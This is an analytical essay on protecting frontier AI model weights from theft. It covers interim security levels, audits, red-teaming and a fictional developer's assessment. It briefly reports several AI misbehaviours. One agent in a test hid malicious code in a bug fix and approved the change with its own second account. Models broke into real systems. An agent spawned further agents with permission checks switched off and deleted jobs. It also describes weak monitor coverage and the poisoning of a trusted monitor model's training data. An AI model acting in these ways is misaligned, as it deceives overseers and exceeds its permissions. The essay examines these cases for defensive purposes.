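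The case shows why an instruction should not be treated as a control. Four years before the theft, the government told agencies to monitor users, and two years later it told them to deal with privileged users. Those measures had still not reached one system where engineers valued their freedom to work. A research cluster at an AI developer could easily be missed in the same way.

ODNI's 2018 controls address several of these weaknesses with monitoring for unusual account use, limits on portable storage and two-person authorisation. If the CIA system had enforced them in 2016, Schulte would have needed help or a way around three barriers. The technology existed long before 2018, so most of the delay came from deciding who had to use it and making sure they did.

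### Defence contractors and self-assessment

Pentagon contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. A contract clause required them to implement a set of NIST security controls by the end of 2017, and the Pentagon initially let them vouch for their own compliance. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the controls. The failures included missing multi-factor login, poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of the sensitive information. RAND expects a company to have dealt with these ordinary problems by SL2.

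The remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires many contractors to be assessed by an independent company to win contracts. The Pentagon published the final programme rule in October 2024, five years after the audit. It began adding the requirement to contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years, starting mainly with self-assessments and making outside certification common from the second year.

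The self-assessment stage lasted at least eight years for most contractors, and it will be permanent for some, because those with less sensitive information can continue to assess themselves. During that time, foreign intelligence services could look for companies whose signed statements were wrong.

Self-assessment was still a useful first stage because it told contractors which controls they needed and gave the Pentagon a promise it could enforce. But the Pentagon could have audited a random sample of contractors from 2018, when the duty began. Instead, it learned in 2019 that many statements were unreliable, then spent years designing a replacement. SB 53 is at a similar stage, since it holds developers to their published promises but lets them judge whether they have kept them.

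The phase-in is long partly because so many contractors need an assessor. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, but few people are qualified to test a weight enclave, a shortage California's legislators recognised when they proposed delaying audits until 2030. A regulator could first train assessors on the controls that are quick to put in place, starting with the inventory of copies and the access list.

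A Pentagon certificate normally lasts three years, and the contractor confirms each year that it still complies. That schedule suits a factory whose network changes slowly. An AI developer might train several new models and open a new data centre within three years, so it would need a new assessment whenever the weights moved to a new cluster.

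## Checking what the controls in place stop

Whoever checks a developer's security, whether a regulator, a customer or the company's own staff, needs a method that starts from the attacker. A list of controls shows what the company has installed, but a thief needs only one route that the list leaves open. The method has seven steps:

1. Name the attacker that the company claims to stop.
2. List every route that attacker could take to the weights.
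3. Match each control to the routes it closes.
4. Find the cheapest route still open.
5. Hire an outside team and tell it to reach the weights.
6. Record how long the company took to notice the team and stop it.
7. Repeat the work after each change to the systems, staff or suppliers.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 follows a similar order, from threat actors and assets to attack vectors, then to security measures and audits.

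### From the attacker to the cheapest route

The assessment starts by defining the attacker, because a claim such as "our weights are secure" is too vague to test. An assessor can try to disprove a claim that ten criminals with $1 million and four months could not copy the weights from any site.

She can start from the 31 attack vectors behind RAND's SL3 controls if the attacker is a gang or an insider, and from the full catalogue of 38 if it is a state. Each vector is a kind of attack, which she has to check against every copy of the weights. Five copies and 31 vectors make 155 combinations, though she can dismiss many quickly. She should talk to the people who run backups, repair machines and manage suppliers, because they may know of copies the security team has forgotten.

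When she matches controls to routes, she asks what each control checks. In July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents open internet access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, one agent hid malicious code in a real bug fix that it proposed to an open-source program, then used a second account of its own to approve the change. A two-person rule that counts accounts instead of people could fail in the same way.

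She also asks who can switch a control off, and whether anyone would notice. For 11 months until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse blocked nothing for about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on its models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they flagged. This failure did not involve weight theft, but an egress cap could also fail unnoticed if one setting controls both the cap and its alarm.

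Suppose an assessor examines Kestrel, the fictional developer, in July 2027, shortly before the outside red team tests the cluster that holds K5. The assessor is looking for the cheapest route open to a criminal gang with $1 million. All the prices are invented.

| Route to the K5 weights | Control in place | What the gang still needs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as someone who may copy them | Two-person authorisation | Two employees' accounts and security keys | $150,000 |
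| Exploit a flaw in the cluster's software | Firewall cap, daily log reading | The flaw, and weeks of unnoticed sending | $250,000 |
| Carry out a disk | Guards, encrypted disks | A bribed technician and the decryption key | $300,000 |
| Restore last night's backup elsewhere | Encryption | The password of any one of 12 IT staff | $8,000 |

Kestrel has every control on its checklist, but they would not stop a dishonest member of the IT staff from stealing the weights by restoring a backup. The monthly count includes the backup, the backup is encrypted, and two people must approve every copy. However, Kestrel wrote the approval rule for engineers who copy the weights, and nobody thought of restoring a backup as copying. The backup also sits outside the firewall, so the cap does not slow the thief down.

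The thief's price is the lowest cost among the open routes, so securing any other route doesn't raise it. If Kestrel doubled its guards and the disk route rose to $600,000, the gang would still pay $8,000. Putting the backup key under two-person authorisation might take an afternoon and would raise the price to $150,000. That is still well within the gang's budget, so Kestrel would need to do more before it could claim to stop this attacker.

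These cost estimates are rough, and the ranking is more useful than the figures. People who attack systems professionally should make the estimates, because defenders tend to cover only the attacks they have already thought of. RAND warns that such estimates are misleading when the attacker is a state.

### Testing the routes and timing the response

The outside team then checks whether the assessor's list is right. Its instructions should set the goal of reaching the weights and let the team choose the route. A contract that lists the systems to attack would probably have omitted Kestrel's backup for the same reason the checklist missed it. The team should make one attempt from outside, one with an ordinary employee's login and one with a supplier's.

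Kestrel can plant a dummy file the same size as the real one behind the same controls and let the testers try to send out the dummy instead. This tests the egress cap and the alarms as well as the locks.

The company should record when the team got in, when it reached the file, when the first alert sounded and when somebody acted on it. Suppose the first alert comes 30 hours after the team starts sending the 1 TB dummy file, and an engineer cuts the connection at 48 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the whole file would be gone in about 22 hours, before the alert. At 1 megabit per second, only 21.6 GB would have left, about 2% of the file. If a thief first made the file 16 times smaller, that 21.6 GB would be about a third of it, and Kestrel would have to react faster.

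A test result holds only until something changes, and the change may look too small to report. Anthropic described one such case in August 2026. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions that nobody had revisited made it start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents, so the deletions were the first sign of a problem. Kestrel could retest the affected routes whenever it adds a cluster, supplier or administrator, which may take a few days, and repeat all the tests every year.

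### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders rarely see all seven steps. They usually have a company's own account, an auditor's opinion, a summary of a red-team test or a list of past incidents.

A self-report is the easiest of these to obtain but also the easiest for the company to shape, so its admissions are more credible than its assurances. In the weight security appendix of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admits that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out of scope.

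Anthropic also expects the problem to grow. It keeps adding computing power at providers whose security is uneven, and attackers' skills may improve faster than defences as models get better. The incentive to steal the weights rises as Anthropic closes other ways to access a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly.

The same appendix lists ten controls, including two-party approval for weight access, egress limits and a rule that holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which. An outsider who wants to rely on one control, such as the egress limits, must therefore assume it may have a weakness. Someone independent should read the full text. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but did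 not.

An audit can show that a control exists and worked in the cases the auditor examined. Audits are good at finding common failures, as when the Pentagon's inspector general found contractors without multi-factor login, but much worse at finding rare ones. If staff opened the weights 3,000 times last year and skipped the second approval five times, an auditor who checks 60 of the records has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five. A program that compares every record with its approval would find all five if the log is complete, so a customer should ask whether the auditor sampled the log or checked all of it.

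Auditors also need to measure how much a control covers. Most checklists would count Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI traffic as a control in place, but the coverage varies widely. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially harmful actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. ai.rud.is notes that the summer's cyber incidents all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an agent could make about 346 requests before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked one of them, and the monitor might not recognise a harmful request when it checks one.

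A red team can prove that an attack route exists, but if it finds none, that shows only that this team found none in the time it had. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. thezvi came to see this as a bad sign, and he has a point, because it means the company already had worse weaknesses. The effort was also small, at three person-weeks. The criminal group in RAND's OC3 category has ten professionals working for several months, or more than 100 person-weeks.

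An incident record shows which controls have failed in practice, without anyone having to guess at costs. But it includes only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

### The Financial Times report and earlier ratings

News outlets have worded the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which relied on two unnamed people, differently. Daily Sabah put OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" SL3, while The Free Press Journal wrote "below" Level 3 in its summary and "at or below" in the article. The difference matters because a company at SL3 can probably keep out a well-funded gang, but it is unclear whether a company below SL3 can.

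Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), on the small news site Paktechstan. If so, the assessors could compare public statements, interviews and known incidents with the benchmark, but could not check whether a control was running on every cluster. They might have missed controls that the companies keep secret, making the rating too low, or counted controls that exist only on paper, making it too high.

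Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and described protecting the most powerful models as a national security matter for government and industry together. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither reply, as reported, includes a security level or a test result.

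Brianna Rosen, who endorsed a similar judgement, told the newspaper that she and others had been warning about this for years. Two of her proposed remedies, isolating systems from outside networks and controlling supply chains, are slow to put in place. Anne Neuberger criticised the gap between what the companies say about AI's risks and what they spend on cybersecurity.

Earlier judgements used different evidence:

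| Date | Who judged | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | RAND | Expert interviews | None of its seven urgent measures in wide use |
| 2026, after the April breach | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Partly Anthropic's February risk report | Leading companies broadly at SL3, some measures nearer SL4 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, on itself | Its own systems | Insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers |
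| December 2026 | Two unnamed people, in the Financial Times | Assessments made without internal access, according to Anthropic | Both companies at or just below SL3 |
| December 2026 | Rosen | Her own study of both companies | Neither fully at SL3 |

The last column's apparent decline in security during 2026 probably reflects disagreement among the judges, who had different evidence and no common test. They agree that neither company can reliably stop a top state, and planners can rely on that finding more than on the exact position around SL3.

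### Thefts, leaks and the controls that failed

The second *International AI Safety Report* identified no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed during 2026 was such a theft. The leaks that RAND counted at Meta and Mistral don't contradict this, because both companies had given copies to outsiders, and press reports traced the leaks to those recipients.

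Companies did lose control of other things in 2026:

| Incident | Control that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| March: the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became public | Checks on what the company publishes | The code was already public |
| April: contractors used Mythos Preview without permission | Security of a supplier's data-collection platform | An outside tip |
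| Disclosed in July: Claude models broke into real computer systems in three incidents | Isolation of a supplier's test environment | A review of old test runs |
| Disclosed in August: an agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster | Permission checks and monitoring | The missing jobs |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the first leak as a mistake, and an egress cap would not have prevented it. In the July case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face the same month also began with agents being tested. Thezvi notes that Anthropic found its own three incidents only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

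Two of the four failures happened at suppliers, whose systems a developer's own checklist can easily leave out. In the last three, something other than live monitoring raised the alarm. Both patterns are reasons for an assessor to spend time on suppliers and alarms, though neither proves anything about the weights, which may be better monitored than a contractor's login or a test environment.

The April case also shows why detection time and response time should be measured separately. According to The Next Web, the contractors' route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic began its 90-minute response. The contractors never had the weight file, but a thief with access to a 1 TB file for two weeks could copy all of it at only 6.6 megabits per second, and a 90-minute response after that would come too late.

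All four incidents in the table come from Anthropic, partly because the company is open. thezvi credits it with revealing a lot that it did not have to. A developer that publishes no risk reports will have a shorter list, whatever its security is like, so counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

Even detailed disclosures leave gaps. After the July incidents, members of Congress led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic for more information, and their follow-up letter, published by Casar's office, lists questions the company had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but the legislators wanted to know which period, models and kinds of test these covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Casar was asking about rogue models, but the same questions would apply to a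 weight theft. A company that announces it found no theft should also publish where it looked and how far back.

### What a year without a detected theft proves

A developer may argue that its controls work because it has never caught a thief. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the developer was to catch one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals a company's weights in a given year, and a 30% chance that the company notices if they do. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 would lose their weights and 60 of those would notice. The other 940 would detect no theft, but 140 of them would have lost their weights. A year with no detection therefore lowers the estimated chance that a company's weights were stolen that year only from 20% to about 15% (140 ÷ 940).

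| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance of a theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The public learns even less than the company, because a company may not disclose a theft it notices. If half of the companies that notice a theft keep it secret, the public learns of thefts at 30 of the 1,000 companies, and 170 of the remaining 970 (17.5%) have also lost their weights. Such secrecy is plausible under California law, which doesn't require companies to report a theft that injures nobody.

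A longer quiet record can even leave more reason to worry, because each year adds another opportunity for an unnoticed theft. If the same odds apply independently each year, the chance that at least one has happened reaches 55% after five quiet years. A long record is also evidence about the odds, but weak evidence. If an assessor initially considers a 20% yearly risk and a 2% one equally likely, five quiet years would lower her probability for the 20% figure only from 50% to 43%.

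The 30% detection rate is the number a developer can do most to change, and staged thefts can measure it. If Kestrel's testers send out the dummy file ten times by different routes and the company catches three of the attempts, the 15% estimate is about right. If it catches nine, a year with no detected thefts is good evidence that nobody of the testers' skill or less has stolen the weights, but weaker evidence that a state with years of practice at staying hidden hasn't.

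## Whether interim measures protect or only reassure

After a quiet year and a finished list of quick controls, a company's directors may conclude that its weights are safe. If the controls stop only some thieves, that conclusion could do more harm than the controls prevent. The argument that interim measures give false reassurance has five steps:

1. Interim security levels leave out the strongest attackers.
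2. Those attackers matter most for the most capable models.
3. Boards, officials and the public take a reached level to mean that the weights are safe.
4. That belief weakens the pressure for slower, deeper work.
5. The same belief lets the developer go on to train more capable models.

If every step holds, a half-protected model can be more dangerous than an unprotected one, because nobody mistakes an unprotected one for safe.

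### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 do leave out the strongest attackers, and their designers admit it. Nobody disputes this step.

Whether the strongest attackers matter most depends on the danger. A model that automates research is worth most to someone with many chips and engineers, which usually means a state. States do try to steal secrets this valuable. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who heads the non-profit Palisade Research, points to China's theft of designs for the American F-35 fighter. He says the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and that the thieves got in through less secure contractors. He also expects that states have already stolen model weights, but he cites no case, and no theft of a frontier model's weights had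 been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025.

The step is weaker for a model that helps novices make known biological weapons. A leading state has its own weapons scientists, so the more worrying thief is a gang or an insider who might sell or publish the weights.

There is little evidence that people assume model weights are safe once a company reaches a given security level. The best of it comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026), the employee who led the rewriting of the company's policy, recalls in his personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 promised. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights would be unable to steal them, while others understood that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic's own staff could believe the more reassuring version, a director who reads a two-page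 summary might too. But that version was close to the written standard until Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, so part of the confusion came from the change itself.

Outside the company, the evidence if anything points the other way. The press reports of December 2026 described OpenAI and Anthropic as vulnerable to states. Thiergart notes in the talk *Security* that developers do not publicly state which RAND level they have reached, so outsiders have few published levels to misinterpret. The step about belief is therefore mostly conjecture, though a company could easily check it by asking each director to name one attacker that its controls would not stop.

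Karnofsky also describes what looks like weakening pressure to improve security. The race to meet ASL-3 spurred security work across Anthropic, especially on egress caps. That urgency had gone when the company turned to the next tier, which he says most people took to mean protection from state-backed programmes. He says this was because the new goals were "daunting and abstract". The company could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

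On Karnofsky's account, staff eased off because the target was out of reach, not because they felt safe. The two causes look the same from the outside but need different remedies. Publishing the remaining gaps helps against complacency, but it does little for people who already know the gaps and see no way to close them. They need a nearer target. Karnofsky had argued for dropping the old requirements, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation. The nuclear and Pentagon precedents show that interim stages can last eight years, but not whether reassurance made them last that long.

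Under Anthropic's earlier policy, interim controls permitted further scaling by design, since the company had to meet the security standard before going ahead. The effect of the controls depended on what it would have done without them. They made a risky step possible if the company would otherwise have waited, but only made that step safer if it would have gone ahead anyway.

Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Since he wrote, OpenAI has held back a large training run and Anthropic has put off another, in each case until security improved. Missing controls can delay a developer, so completing them can let it proceed. But those delays lasted only weeks. On present evidence, an interim measure might bring a dangerous model forward by a month or two, far less than would be needed to show that the measure does more harm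 than good.

### Stopping the more numerous thieves

The most direct defence of interim measures appears in *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The post estimates that companies are at least several years from SL5 and does not play down the danger. It defends interim measures on the grounds that it matters how many thieves get the model and who they are. A leading state's spies might share a stolen copy with allies, but they have good reason to guard it because they do not want a terrorist group to have it either.

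Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 criminal groups each have a 3% chance of stealing a company's weights in a given year, three states each have a 20% chance, and the attempts are independent. Interim controls cut each criminal group's chance to 0.3% and leave each state's chance unchanged.

| | At least one gang succeeds | At least one state succeeds | Anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 46% | 49% | 72% |
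| After the controls | 6% | 49% | 52% |

Interim measures modestly reduce the chance that the weights leak at all, from 72% to 52%, but they cut the risk that a gang will sell or publish them by almost nine-tenths. Much of the disagreement over interim measures arises because people are looking at different risks.

The controls also lay technical and institutional foundations for later measures. Karnofsky found that writing Anthropic's public report on ASL-3 forced staff to collect information from across the company, which showed them its weakest points. When colleagues later wanted to loosen a safeguard, they would remark that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also observes that officials are much more willing to require practices that developers already follow. A cap that already works at one company is therefore more likely to become a rule for all of them than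 one that has only been proposed.

Ladish gives a reason to worry even if only states can steal model weights. An aligned model stays safe partly because its developer deploys it carefully. Someone willing to steal a model, probably under pressure to catch up, is less likely to take that care and may train the model further in ways its developer would have avoided. A state could also lose its copy to another thief. Reducing the number of thieves helps, but a single one rushing to catch up could still cause a catastrophe.

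### Preparing for theft instead

Others think all of this misses the point, because no developer can keep a file that it uses every day from a determined state. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, calls people who hold this view, or who think that the protection would cost too much, "security doomers". He takes them seriously before disagreeing. (Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI.)

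An attacker needs to succeed only once and has many ways in. Iran guarded its Natanz uranium plant closely, and the United States and Israel still sabotaged it. Chinese hackers stole millions of American security-clearance applications. AI companies are easier targets than either, since their software changes constantly and they cannot insist on clearances without losing many of their best researchers. If theft will happen anyway, the money should go toward limiting the damage, for example by hardening power grids and hospitals against cyberattack and preparing for disease outbreaks.

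Brundage replies that security should focus on weights. He thinks it would cost too much to protect most research ideas, which an employee can pass on in a sentence. Weights are easier to protect because they are large and because almost no use of a model, even by researchers, requires anyone to read them. He compares them to the secret keys that secure internet commerce. Companies use these keys constantly and a thief could make billions from them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe because the systems that use a key never reveal it.

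The comparison only partly holds, because weights are far too large for the kind of device that guards a key. Brundage's other example is nuclear weapons, which their owners guard far more often than they use. He shows that nobody has proved the task impossible, but not that anyone can do it. RAND's 2026 design for running finished models on isolated sites supports him for that one use. The doomers still have the stronger argument about research clusters where hundreds of people try new code every day.

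Their practical advice does not count against interim measures, because the people who stockpile vaccines or repair hospital networks are mostly not the people who would cap a data centre's traffic. If theft is likely, each month that a cap holds is another month to prepare. A developer can also prepare, by deciding in advance whom to warn as soon as it discovers a theft and what to tell them about the model.

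### Whether SL4 is enough for models that speed up research

Other critics accept that security can work but think developers aim too low. Ladish argues that leading companies need SL5 because we can realistically expect the strongest states to make them top-priority targets, and SL4 is not meant to stop attacks at that level of priority.

The case is strongest for models that do research. Unlike a thief who copies an ordinary product, one who copies an automated researcher can use it as a research staff and start improving the model at once. The developer may have planned to use its lead for safety work, but it loses that time if a rival has the same model the next day.

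Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 at this stage because the company wants developers to protect against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so if the leading states had joined, SL4 might well be enough against everyone else.

No such regime binds those states today. Without one, the strongest plausible attacker is a top state that treats the theft as a priority, and by Anthropic's own reasoning the recommendation should rise to SL5. The policy partly allows for this, since it makes the level depend on who the attackers are. But a reader who sees only "SL4" in a summary would miss that condition, which is the kind of misreading to expect if the false-reassurance argument is right.

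Anthropic's leaders thought in early 2026 that models might cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to stop state-backed theft by then except a pause, perhaps of years, or security so strict that it amounts to one. Ladish largely agrees about the difficulty. He guesses, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he expects commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 and a few of them perhaps to SL4. He concludes that government has to step in, while Karnofsky concludes that a company should set goals it can reach.

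Both could be right about weights and still leave out sabotage, which the Apollo Research author argues would be easier than theft. An SL5 network can limit what goes out, but researchers have to bring in large amounts of data to train models. Suppose a developer uses a small trusted model to check the actions of a powerful one it does not trust. An enemy who planted a hidden flaw in the small model's training examples could disable the check without copying anything. A developer that announced SL5 for its weights but nothing for its data might reassure people about theft, the less likely disaster, while remaining open to sabotage.

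### The careless rival

Karnofsky gives the best version of Anthropic's argument that pausing alone lets the least careful companies set the pace. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. A pause would probably not alarm officials either, because of what he calls the "grey zone", the long period between when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe and when it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Announcing a pause under those conditions would look like a false alarm. He adds that a company leading the race can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out.

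The Apollo Research author adds that strict security may slow safety research more than it slows the race for capability. Much safety work consists of many people testing the most powerful model available, often in unplanned ways, and strict rules limit this kind of work most. The author still supports strict security, calling the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose product could cause extreme harm.

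Theft also hands the lead to a rival, and all of it at once. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, strict security slows its work by a fraction *s*, and a thief would otherwise take the weights with probability *p* in a given year. The slowdown costs 12 × *s* months of lead per year, and theft costs an average of *p* × *L*. They are equal when

*s* = *p* × *L* ÷ 12

With a four-month lead and a 20% chance of theft, the expected loss from theft equals the loss from slower development when strict security slows work by just under 7%. With a 12-month lead and a 50% chance, the two losses are equal at a 50% slowdown. The formula overstates the benefit of strict security by assuming that it stops every theft, but it also leaves out any harm the thief does with the model.

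With leads as short as they are today, the competitive argument is strong against a full SL5 network but weak against most interim measures. Shortening an access list might slow research by 1 or 2%, well below the break-even point. A developer that cites careless rivals as a reason to skip that step is probably misapplying an argument that fits a full SL5 network. Protecting the developer's lead would not justify building SL5 soon, so the case for it has to rest on the damage a thief could do.

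The usual reply to concerns about careless rivals is to make every developer bear the burden of security. Ladish calls the problem a tragedy of the commons and wants government to require strong security of all leading developers. Brundage would reduce the burden with public money for confidential computing and openly published software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to Anthropic abandoning its earlier commitment in the meantime. A developer that drops a commitment because of careless rivals gives other developers the same reason to drop theirs. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies can sometimes manage a few weeks' delay alone, but nobody has tried it for a year.

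### How long a secret stays valuable

A control does not have to hold forever. It succeeds if theft takes longer than the secret stays valuable:

time to break in + time to copy > time until others have the same ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. A thief who needs longer than that to steal a closed model could instead wait and download an equally good open one.

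This improves on Brundage's measure of success, which is to make stealing a model cost more than recreating it. RAND assumes a top-priority operation may have a budget of up to $1 billion, more than ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4, so on cost alone a state might as well train its own model. But a state that cannot buy enough chips cannot train one at any budget, and one that can would still need months, so a thief mainly gains time.

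The table applies the rule to the 1 TB file from the earlier calculations. Copying that file takes 93 days under a cap of 1 megabit per second, or about six days if the thief shrinks it to one-sixteenth of its size.

| Situation | Time the thief needs | Time the secret lasts | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang starts after release, breaks in after five months, copies the full file | 8 months | 4 months | Nothing |
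| Intruder is already inside at release, copies the full file | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Intruder is already inside at release, copies a compressed file | 6 days | 4 months | Almost 4 months |
| The same intruder, four months before release | 6 days | 8 months | Almost 8 months |

An intruder already inside does not have to break in again for each new model, so the months a state spends getting in protect only the models the company finishes during that time. After that, the defender can rely only on detection and the time it takes to copy the weights.

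Expensive security that takes years to build can be worthwhile even if comparable models become freely available after about four months, because it protects each new model while it is the newest. The four-month lag is also an average, and the lag may be longer for the abilities that matter.

If open models lag the leaders by one, two, two, three and 12 months in five abilities, the average lag is four months. Open models might match the leaders in chat within a month and in maths within two, but take a year to match them in designing dangerous biological agents, for instance because their developers kept hazardous material out of the training data. Stealing a leading model's weights would then give a thief that last ability a year early, and a control that holds for six months would cover only half of that year. Planners should therefore use the longest plausible lag among the abilities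 listed in their capability triggers.

Averages also treat every month the same. A model that is only slightly better than open models in most respects may be the first that can take a novice through the one step where all earlier attempts failed. If the thief uses it for that in the second month, an open model that catches up in the fourth does not undo the harm.

The lag can also change. If the leading developer automates its research and doubles its pace, four months of delay covers what used to be eight months of progress. The Apollo Research author expects several groups to stay within a year of the leader, probably helped by theft. If theft helps followers keep up, better security would lengthen the lag, and developers would then need to protect each secret for longer.

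The months of delay a control provides are also useful only if somebody uses them. A developer whose new model finds serious flaws in common software could warn the makers at once. If they repair the flaws in ten weeks and the cap holds for 12, the cap has helped prevent that danger, but if nobody warns them, it has only delayed it.

### Four conditions

An interim measure protects people, at least for a time, if it stops the attacker it is meant to stop and does not encourage the belief that nothing more is needed. Each weak point in the false-reassurance argument suggests a condition for such protection.

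Interim security levels can leave out some attackers without doing harm, as long as the developer tells readers which ones. "Our weights are secure" doesn't do this. "This should stop ten criminals with $1 million, and will not stop a state" is specific enough that a director who has read it cannot easily mistake the interim level for safety.

**It discloses the gaps.** Even a control that stops the named attacker leaves routes open, such as a disk carried out of the building. METR, which developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023, made a strong recommendation on disclosure at the time. If a company kept scaling because others posed unacceptable risks, it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using an exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that wording because the evidence of danger is seldom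 that clear, but a company doesn't need such evidence to say what a control does not cover. Details that would help a thief can go only to the board and a regulator, provided the public learns what kind of gap exists.

**It has an expiry date.** As in Kestrel's plan, the company stops relying on the measure on a set date, which addresses the worry that pressure for deeper work will fade. Many plans have no such date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that company policies are vague about which extra security measures their riskier internal models would get, and when, or don't cover this at all. The date also has to be believable. Karnofsky concludes from Anthropic's experience that ambitious but achievable goals are the ones that move a company. He compares them to a runner's goals, since a runner trying to beat a personal best will go faster than one chasing the world record.

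For an interim measure to protect, the company has to decide in advance what will happen if the replacement is late. Otherwise the measure becomes permission to continue indefinitely.

The most serious objection is to the last condition, because a severe consequence can distort the judgement that triggers it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he was glad to be rid of the pressure. GovAI lists this incentive among the reasons for the new policy.

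Karnofsky would rely on embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews, which he believes were already the main pressures under the old policy. These probably work where staff care about the goal, but if a company's leaders don't care, nobody is embarrassed by missing it.

A better answer is to have the consequence follow from a missed date, checked by an outside tester. Whether a hardware limit was running on 31 December is a matter of fact, which leaves much less room for dispute than whether a model can "dramatically accelerate" research. That is a matter of opinion, and people with something to lose will argue about it. The consequence should also be small enough that the company will carry it out. A commitment to keep one model off customers' premises is believable, but a commitment to end all research probably isn't.

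### Two caps

Kestrel's firewall cap and the egress cap that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are the same kind of control, but they come with different promises.

| Condition | Kestrel's cap | Anthropic's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker named | Yes: organised criminals and insiders | Yes: most attackers, but not state programmes that target the company or sophisticated insiders |
| Gaps disclosed | Only after the July assessment | Largely: Anthropic called the cap experimental and admitted exceptions, but withheld the rate |
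| Expiry dated | 31 December 2027, with one extension of up to 45 days | None |
| Consequence fixed | Kestrel withdraws K5 from sale | None |

Kestrel's cap did not pass at first. The company did not know about the gap around its backup until the assessor found it, so it could not have disclosed it. Nobody had lied, but customers would still have been wrong to rely on the cap. The cap meets all four conditions once Kestrel puts the backup key under two-person authorisation and publishes the remaining routes, such as a disk carried out in a technician's bag. If the hardware limit is late, K5 comes off the market, so the sales team has as much reason as the security team to make sure the limit is ready on time.

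Anthropic's cap fails on the last two. The company expects to tighten the cap but has not published a date. It has promised not to weaken its ASL-3 protections, but that does not require it to tighten the cap. The hardening goal in its roadmap is not binding either, so the company would not have to act if the cap were still too loose in 2028.

Because the cap fails the test, it could be used in place of the stronger control for years without anyone having decided that it should be. It may still be a good control. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, runs it on real systems and has disclosed more about it than most companies disclose about anything in this field. The cap may well stop more thieves today than anything a smaller firm could build.

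Anthropic's delay of its next training run already came with a date and a consequence. If the company had also tied the delay to an independently tested cap on the new cluster, that cap would have met all four conditions.
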